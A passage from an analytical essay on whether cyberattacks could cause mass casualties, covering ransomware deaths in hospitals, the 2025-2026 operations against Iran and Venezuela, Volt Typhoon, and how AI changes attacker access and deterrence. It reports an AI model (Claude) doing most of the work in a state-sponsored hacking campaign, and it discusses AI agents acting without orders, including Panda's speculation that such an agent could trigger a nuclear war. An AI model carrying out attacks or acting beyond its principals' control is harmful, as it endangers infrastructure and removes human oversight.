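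The evidence that ransomware kills patients is strong but not conclusive. In the working paper, McGlave and colleagues found no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. Some of the patients may have been close to death anyway, so that the attack changed only when or where they died, or the effect may have been too small to detect over the longer period.

The numbers are also small by the standards of the Pearl Harbor warnings. "Dying in a hospital is still a really unlikely event," Neprash told New Hampshire Public Radio (2023). If, for illustration, each of the 163 hospitals had 50 Medicare inpatients when it was attacked, one extra death per hundred would mean about 80 deaths over six years. The attack on Pearl Harbor killed about 2,400 people in one morning. Lonergan's phrase "don't kill people" no longer holds, and her count of one indirect death is almost certainly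 far too low, but ransomware is still not a mass-casualty weapon.

### Venezuela and Iran

In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan. Cyber Command had disrupted a military system connected to the sites, which helped stop Iran from firing missiles at the aircraft, officials said in The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*. The hackers targeted a single weak point on the network, possibly a router or a server, because breaking into a system inside one of the fortified sites would have been harder.

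On 3 January 2026 American forces seized Maduro in Caracas. President Trump said the city's lights had gone out "due to a certain expertise we have", and officials credited cyber operations with cutting the power and disrupting radar and handheld radios. But the evidence that a cyberattack caused the blackout is weak. RUSI's commentary notes that American forces also used jamming and graphite bombs, which disable electrical grids, and that Venezuela's grid had been failing for years. It argues that the raid depended on disabling the air defences, which jamming or bombs could have done with or without a blackout.

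Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in September 2026 that cyber operations had made it possible to locate Maduro and seize him within four minutes of landing, according to Matishak (2026) in *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*. Ellis was praising his own agency, but if he is right, the most valuable cyber operation of the raid was espionage.

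Lonergan told The Record in February 2026 that the two operations were "ideal use cases" for cyber operations that enable conventional force. She expected more such operations and thought this "a good thing" because it suggested that people were ceasing to see cyber as a uniquely dangerous capability. She also warned against generalising from the two operations to a conflict with an adversary like China. Demand has grown, and in September the Pentagon's cyber chief, Katie Sutton, said that requests for cyber operations far exceeded what the military could supply (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*).

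The larger American and Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February, after Lonergan made her comments, followed the same pattern. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said cyber and space operations had disrupted Iran's communications and sensors. Israel used hacked traffic cameras and mobile networks to confirm that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was meeting officials at his compound, and a strike there killed him. Another operation disrupted nearby phones so that his guards could not receive a warning. Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, argues that such advantages fade fast. Bombing changes people's routines, which makes the cameras less useful, and about four hours into the attack Iran shut down its own internet.

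These cases fit Lonergan's claim that cyber operations play a supporting role. In each one, the United States or Israel had already decided to use force, and bombs or soldiers determined the outcome. They also don't refute her argument about escalation, since no cyberattack provoked the fighting.

These operations fit less well with other things Lonergan wrote in 2022. She called cyber operations a "nonlethal instrument of statecraft" that "by their very nature are designed to avoid war", and said they were hard to use against strategically significant targets. The air defences around Iran's nuclear sites were strategically significant, and the hacked cameras helped to kill a head of state. She had also criticised officials for treating cyber like any other weapon. By 2026 the acting head of Cyber Command was telling senators that the military now treated a cyber capability "just like we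 would a kinetic capability", and Lonergan welcomed the trend. Her theory describes cyber operations between rivals who want to avoid war much better than it describes operations by a country that has chosen to go to war.

In these operations, the United States used the world's strongest cyber forces against much weaker states. The operations are therefore poor evidence of whether anyone could carry out a "cyber Pearl Harbor" against the United States.

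### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon is the hardest case for Lonergan because the Chinese military's hackers already have access to American infrastructure but have not used it to disrupt anything. Lonergan and Poznansky (2025) complain in *A Tale of Two Typhoons* that policymakers confuse this preparation for a possible attack with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese espionage operation that has a similar name under Microsoft's naming system. Salt Typhoon broke into telecommunications companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and reportedly reached the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance.

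The two operations call for different remedies. China already has what Salt Typhoon stole, and the United States spies in the same way, so Lonergan and Poznansky see little hope of deterring such operations and recommend better defence and counterintelligence. China gains from Volt Typhoon mainly if it uses the access later, which it is unlikely to do outside a crisis or war, so they conclude that the best way to prevent an attack is to deter the war. If China decided to fight the United States over Taiwan, they think little could stop it from attacking networks the American military needs. It might spare civilian targets for fear of uniting the American public or suffering similar disruption at home.

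Lonergan and Poznansky also offer a precedent. In 2018 the US government accused Russia of penetrating energy, nuclear, water, aviation and other sectors. As of February 2025, Russia did not appear to have used that access to disrupt anything in the United States, even after it invaded Ukraine and Americans feared that it would. Access therefore does not automatically lead to attack. But Russia was not fighting the United States and had good reason to avoid doing so. The precedent is weak evidence of what China would do in a direct war over Taiwan, when Lonergan and Poznansky themselves expect it to use its access.

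American officials have described the danger much more starkly. Jen Easterly, then head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, told Congress that Volt Typhoon could endanger American lives by disrupting pipelines, cutting telecommunications, polluting water facilities and crippling transport. Mike Waltz, later Trump's national security adviser, spoke of "cyber time bombs".

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is harder to dismiss as an alarmist because he says in *Typhoons in Cyberspace* that the overall cyber threat has been remarkably stable and that claims of constant worsening are untrue. He distinguishes Volt Typhoon from Salt Typhoon, as Lonergan and Poznansky do. But he calls Volt Typhoon "a direct military threat to the western way of life" and asks readers to imagine dozens or hundreds of simultaneous attacks like the one on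 Colonial Pipeline. Victims could not pay to end them, because the attacker would not want money. Martin acknowledges that when he wrote in 2025, China had not activated anything and the US government saw no sign that it intended to.

The hospital research partly supports Martin's worry about simultaneous attacks. McGlave and colleagues found that nearby hospitals took in nearly all the emergency patients who no longer went to the attacked hospitals, with no detectable rise in deaths among their own patients. This would have been much harder if the nearby hospitals had also lost their computers, power or water. Most of the reassuring cases on record are isolated attacks, where outside help was available.

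Lonergan and Poznansky do not estimate how much damage Volt Typhoon could do, and neither Easterly nor Martin shows that China could cause so many outages at once or keep them going. Martin's scenario requires access to many networks, but the attackers would also need tools that work on each system and would have to go undetected until they used them.

### What 35 years without a catastrophe can prove

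Experts have warned of an electronic Pearl Harbor since 1991, but none had happened by 2026. A simple calculation, which is not one of Lonergan's arguments, illustrates what this record can rule out. If the yearly chance of such an attack is a constant *p*, the chance of 35 years in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^35. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 8 percent. At the 95 percent confidence level, the record therefore rules out a yearly chance much above 8 percent, but is compatible with anything lower.

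Thirty-five years without a catastrophe is strong evidence against the highest estimates of the risk. If the yearly chance had been 20 percent, the odds of getting through that period unharmed would have been about 1 in 2,500. But 8 percent a year would still mean a better-than-even chance of a catastrophe within the next decade. The record is also nearly useless for telling small risks apart, which a government would want to do. A yearly chance of 1 percent would produce 35 clean years about 70 percent of the time, and a chance of 0.1 percent would do so about 97 percent of the time.

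The inference is weaker still, because the chance has surely changed over time. Far less infrastructure was online in 1991, so the early years provide little evidence. If only the last 15 years are informative, the ceiling on that chance rises from 8 percent to about 18 percent.

A bigger problem is that China and Russia may have held back because they feared American retaliation. If so, the quiet years are weak evidence of what their hackers could do in a major war, when they would fear retaliation less. The record also depends partly on luck. Two million people might have lost power if Ukraine's defenders had missed the intrusion in April 2022, but a count of catastrophes treats that near miss the same as no attempt.

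The record of past attacks could also become a poor guide to future ones. Serious attacks on infrastructure have so far required skilled people and long preparation, and new technology could make either requirement much easier to meet.

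## Whether AI changes the argument

AI is the technology most likely to make attacks on infrastructure easier, and Lonergan has written about it several times since late 2025, mostly in connection with deterrence and nuclear risk. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, an essay for Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Lonergan (2025) complained of "a great deal of hype" about how military AI would affect deterrence and stability. Her example was the claim by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could tempt a great power into a disarming first strike. She contrasted this with Edward Geist's view that AI may help armies deceive each other, which would make such a strike harder to carry out. She agreed with Michael Horowitz that AI is a "general-purpose"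 technology, closer to electricity than to a nuclear weapon.

Lonergan limited the essay to existing technology, though she thought many of her points could also apply to later systems. Five months later, in April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos was finding and exploiting software flaws that nobody had known about.

In the essay, Lonergan wrote that AI increases the speed and scale of both cyber attack and defence, but she did not say which side gains more. She also argued that a threat may be more credible if an AI system will carry it out at great speed, because the target has less chance of stopping it. But the target also has to believe that giving in will spare it, which is harder if nobody can call the system off. AI therefore makes one condition for coercion easier to meet, but it adds to the difficulty of the one that she and Poznansky had thought might be hardest.

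She sounded more alarmed the following summer. In *The US military is not organized for cyber war*, Lonergan and Montgomery (2026) wrote that AI "will only increase the speed and scale of cyber operations" and is making cyberspace "faster and more dangerous". They made both remarks in passing while arguing for a Cyber Force, and neither includes an estimate of how much damage to expect.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November, Lonergan (2026) pointed out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the agreement has no means of enforcement or verification and would not slow either country's AI development. She judged it instead as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that rivals take to make war by mistake less likely, as Washington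 and Moscow did in the Cold War. Columbia SIPA quotes her as writing that neither country wants to "stumble into an AI-triggered war". In the paper, she worries most about the use of AI in nuclear forces and military decisions. In October she had discussed cyber coercion on the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Irregular Warfare Podcast*, with Volt Typhoon and the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures as the cases.

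Lonergan does not appear to have directly addressed whether AI could let a cyberattack kill large numbers of people or cripple a country. But AI could affect her case against the Pearl Harbor warnings if it changes any of the four premises the case depends on: usable access is scarce and easily lost, effects are brief and reversible, effects are hard to control, and states hold back for fear of retaliation.

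### Access is scarce and easily lost

AI weakens this premise more than any other. Finding an unknown flaw and turning it into a working attack used to require rare specialists, but Claude Mythos can do both. An attacker with such a model can risk losing its access to a network, because it may find a replacement within days. It could even reveal one way in to prove that a threat is serious, while keeping others hidden. That would ease the problem that Lonergan and Poznansky thought so damaging to cyber coercion, that warning the victim destroys the threat.

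Kraprayoon and Ee point out in *When AI runs the operations* that the White House, in its March 2026 cyber strategy, promises to use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, for disruption as well as defence. They also cite a campaign that Anthropic attributed in November 2025 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. By Anthropic's account, the hackers used its model Claude against about 30 organisations, and Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The hackers got into only a few of the targets, and Claude sometimes made up login details that did not work. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the low success rate is not very reassuring.

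A flaw in a common program still does not give an attacker access to a particular power station. The attacker also has to reach the machines that control the equipment, which may be old, unusual and separate from the office network. Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. Lennart Maschmeyer, a scholar of cyber conflict, argues that AI favours defence. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that attackers will benefit in the short term and defenders in the long term. It gives the example of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which detected intruders almost at once with the help of AI agents.

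The long-term argument is plausible because a software company can search its own code before selling it, and each flaw it removes is gone for every customer who installs the update. But the short term could last for years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported in November 2026 on Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 percent had a fix. Power and water companies are often slower than most to install fixes because they can't easily switch off their equipment.

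Criminals gain more from AI than the Chinese or Russian governments do, since those governments already had skilled hackers. An AI agent acting without orders could look for access with the same skill and would not need to recruit anyone.

### Effects are brief and reversible

Bahrami and co-authors have argued that AI could make cyber operations rival physical force. To make a cyber Pearl Harbor rival physical force, AI would have to prolong the damage as well as help attackers get in more often. Plenty of access can itself prolong the damage, because an attacker can strike again as soon as the victim recovers and can hit many places at once so that they compete for the same repair crews.

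Most cyberattacks damage data or software, which a prepared victim can restore from backups. AI mostly doesn't change that, as long as the attacker has not destroyed the backups. It also cannot make a wrecked machine harder to replace, and it helps defenders work out what went wrong and rebuild computer systems faster.

Brief effects can still matter in a war. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a war game in which AI agents attacked American ports on China's behalf. A three-day disruption was valuable because troops and munitions had to move through the ports, and because officials in Washington lost time working out whether Beijing was sending a signal or starting a war. The attacker wanted delay more than permanent damage. This is a good argument for protecting ports, but it concerns military advantage rather than mass harm. It also fits Lonergan's view that cyber operations play a supporting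 role, since the delay helps China only if its forces use it.

Criminals profit from damage they can undo, so they are more likely to use AI for more ransomware attacks than to cause a new kind of catastrophe. Those attacks could still kill many people. If they became ten times as common and each did the same harm, the toll in American hospitals over six years would rise from roughly 80 deaths to 800, still only a third of the toll at Pearl Harbor. It would be higher if attacks disabled neighbouring hospitals at the same time.

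### Effects are hard to control

Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber operations face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Hackers who want a fast or severe effect tend to lose control over the result. AI may loosen this constraint. A model can analyze a target's systems in much less time, and an attacker can rehearse on a copy before attacking the real systems.

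A commander who hands a cyber operation to an AI agent can't predict the agent's next step, and so has less control than one who directs human hackers. Lonergan notes that even the engineers who build these models struggle to explain why one produced a particular output, and that people may be unable to stop actions taken at machine speed.

AI could make cyberattacks easier or harder to control, depending on how much the attacker cares about control. A government planning a precise strike will test its tools and limit what an agent may do, but a government in a hurry may not. The difficulty of controlling an attack was never much protection against attackers who don't mind who gets hurt, and lack of control made NotPetya more harmful. It also offers little protection against criminals who rent a tool they barely understand, and least of all against an agent acting without orders, because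 no commander has tried to limit what it does.

### States fear retaliation

AI changes this premise least for governments. A state that killed thousands of Americans would risk a military response whether people or software had done the hacking. Attribution may get harder as more groups use the same models and leave similar traces, but an attack that large would prompt an enormous investigation, and few countries would have a motive.

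Lonergan wrote in her essay that great powers have struggled to deter each other from hacking in general but have done better at deterring specific attacks in specific circumstances. She thought the same pattern might hold for AI. If it does, threats of retaliation won't stop the spread of AI-assisted hacking but could still prevent its worst uses by states, at least until a war begins.

Criminals have no cities that a government could bomb in retaliation, but they fear arrest, and many avoid targets that would lead a superpower to pursue them. That restraint depends on judgement, and AI makes dangerous tools available to people with less of it.

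Fear does not restrain an AI agent acting without orders, unless its makers have trained it to weigh consequences. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) connects such agents to an old problem in nuclear strategy, in which a third party sets off a war between two nuclear powers. Strategists usually imagined the third party as a small nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group with something to gain, but Panda suggests that it could be an AI. He offers the idea as speculation but calls it a plausible near-term problem, and says that the AI mishaps of summer 2026 prompted it.

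AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a similar warning from American and Chinese security experts. If an AI system launched a military cyber operation, they say, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Lonergan's account of why cyber incidents stay limited depends on leaders having time to find out what happened and choose a mild response, and minutes may not be enough for that.

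The incident channel she wrote about would help here by giving a government a quick way to say that it was not behind an attack. But a guilty government would say the same thing. Without a way to verify the denial, the channel helps only if each side is willing to believe the other, and they are least willing in a crisis.

### The attacks of late 2026

By autumn 2026 attackers were clearly using AI to carry out more cyberattacks. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or buying illicit access to better ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

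Japan's figures are more dramatic. Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but nobody has published a firm figure for how many. One break-in at a shared supplier can also produce many reports.

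On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*. This is the closest of these reports to the Pearl Harbor scenario, although targeting a power company falls far short of disabling it.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* puts the total at more than 100,000 software flaws by mid-November, over double the figure for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that attackers still exploit only about 1.4 percent of the flaws. If that share has held steady, the number of flaws that attackers exploit has also doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

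These figures count attempts, break-ins or flaws, not deaths or days without power. They are strong evidence that gaining access has become easier, as people who think AI changes the argument predict. So far they contain no evidence that AI has made the effects of an attack more severe, which is consistent with the focus on mundane harms among analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. But a few months is a short time, and the governments with the best hackers have good reason to save their strongest capabilities for a war.

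### Weaknesses in cryptography

A different kind of risk came to light in December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

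Most hacking exploits a mistake in one program or at one company. A serious weakness in a widely used form of cryptography would expose everyone who relied on it at the same time, however careful they had been. It could also interfere with the repair, because computers use digital signatures to check that an update comes from the software's maker. An attacker who could forge signatures might disguise malicious software as the fix.

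Past incidents are little guide to how much harm a weakness in a current cryptographic method could do. The nearest precedent is Flame, spying software that researchers discovered in 2012. Its makers exploited an outdated cryptographic method to forge a Microsoft signature and passed their program off as a Windows update. They spied on a limited number of computers, and Microsoft could abandon the old method because better ones were already in use. If a current method turned out to be weak, a replacement might not be ready.

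The companies have not published the details, so outsiders can't judge whether the weaknesses are nearly that serious. Even a severe weakness would mainly give an attacker access and secrets. An attacker who wanted a blackout would still have to use them to cause physical damage.

### From a software flaw to a long blackout

The table breaks a hypothetical attack on a power company into steps to show where AI helps most. The attacker has to complete every step to cause mass deaths.

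| Step | What AI changes | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Much faster and cheaper | Defenders can find and fix the same flaw |
| Entering the company's network | Faster, and possible at many companies at once | Monitoring, which AI also improves |
| Reaching the controls | Somewhat faster | Separate networks and unfamiliar equipment |
| Cutting the power | Better planning | Safety devices and differences between sites |
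| Keeping it off for weeks | Repeated attacks | Manual operation, spare parts and repair crews |
| Causing mass deaths | Very little | Generators, fuel, water supplies, weather and outside help |

AI makes the biggest difference in the top rows of the table, but the number of deaths depends mostly on the bottom rows. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, crews drove to the substations and worked the switches by hand. A power company that can do this will usually restore power long before hospital generators run out of fuel, but one that has automated everything and let its manual skills lapse may not.

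A blackout lasting weeks would probably require damage to large equipment. Manufacturers build big transformers to order, and a replacement can take years. AI might help an attacker work out how to damage one, but some of the devices that protect transformers don't depend on software a hacker can reach.

Blackouts with other causes give some idea of how many people a blackout caused by a cyberattack might kill. In February 2021 a winter storm left more than four million homes in Texas without power, some for days. The state counted 246 deaths, most from the cold, and the storm would have killed some of those people even without the blackout. To kill as many people as the attack on Pearl Harbor, a cyberattack would have to cause a wider or longer blackout, or strike in worse conditions.

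AI could make the wider blackout more feasible. Suppose an attacker needs access to ten power companies on the same day and has an independent 50 percent chance of still being inside each one. The attacker will have access to all ten about one time in a thousand. If AI raises each chance to 90 percent by quickly replacing lost access, this rises to about one time in three. Neighbouring companies would then have no crews or spare parts to lend. The attacker would still have to turn access into lasting damage on ten different sets of equipment, which is much harder to speed up.
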